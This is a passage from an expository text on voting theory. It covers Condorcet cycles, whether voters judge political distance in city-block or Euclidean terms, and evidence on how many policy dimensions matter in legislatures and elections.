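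With three candidates, majority voting can cycle only if each of Condorcet's three rankings has more supporters than its reverse. One of the three always puts a given candidate, M, last, and its reverse puts M first. So there is no cycle if each ranking that puts M last has no more supporters than its reverse.

One would expect a Condorcet winner if voters had single-peaked preferences, if the electorate were nearly symmetric in the plane, or if one candidate were simply popular, so the ballots do not determine which explanation is right. Begich beat two opponents, but the ballots do not establish whether he would have beaten every position an opponent might have taken.

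### Which distance, and how many dimensions

The city-block theorem guarantees a stable point to any group in the plane, so it matters a good deal whether people judge politics that way. Humphreys and Laver review three studies that compared city-block with Euclidean distance, and all three favour city-block:

- James Enelow, Nancy Mendell and Subha Ramesh (1988) modelled how people evaluate one candidate relative to another, and the city-block version did better on a range of diagnostic tests.
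- Anders Westholm (1997) predicted how Norwegian survey respondents rated parties from their positions on several issues. City-block distance fitted better than Euclidean distance, squared or not.
- Jeffrey Grynaviski and Bryce Corrigan (2006) found the same for attitudes to American presidential candidates, across many versions of the model.

Psychologists also find that city-block distance fits similarity judgments when people perceive the features separately, so that a difference on one does not affect how large a difference on another seems. It is not obvious whether voters perceive a tax rate and a spending level separately in this sense. Humphreys and Laver themselves call the right distance for politics an open question.

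City-block and Euclidean distance are hard to tell apart because they usually rank options the same way. If two options lie at random in a disc around a voter's ideal point, the two distances rank them differently with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or 9.5%. If the options differ on only one issue, the rankings are always the same. Most of the information in surveys about which distance fits better therefore comes from how strongly people like each candidate, rather than which one they prefer. To use these ratings, a researcher must assume how they fall with distance, which is not necessary for analysing majority voting.

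Even if city-block distance clearly fit the data better than Euclidean distance, that would not prove that the theorem's conditions hold. A Minkowski distance of order 1.1 would probably also fit better than Euclidean distance, but it does not guarantee a stable outcome. A better fit would also not show that all voters weigh the issues alike. Westholm's respondents had positions on several issues, not just two.

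Evidence on the number of dimensions comes mostly from legislatures. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a single left-right line correctly classifies more than four fifths of individual votes in the history of the United States Congress, and that a second dimension adds little. Black's theorem still does not apply, since voters who are almost on one line can lack an unbeaten point. But the finding suggests that the yolk is small, which leaves little room for cycles that matter.

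Voters' rankings fit spatial models less well than legislators' votes do. The best two-dimensional fits that Escoffier and colleagues found left out a large share of voters in sets with six or seven candidates. Scottish council elections average seven candidates, yet almost 99% have a Condorcet winner. A good two-dimensional fit therefore probably doesn't explain why Condorcet winners are so common in elections of that size.
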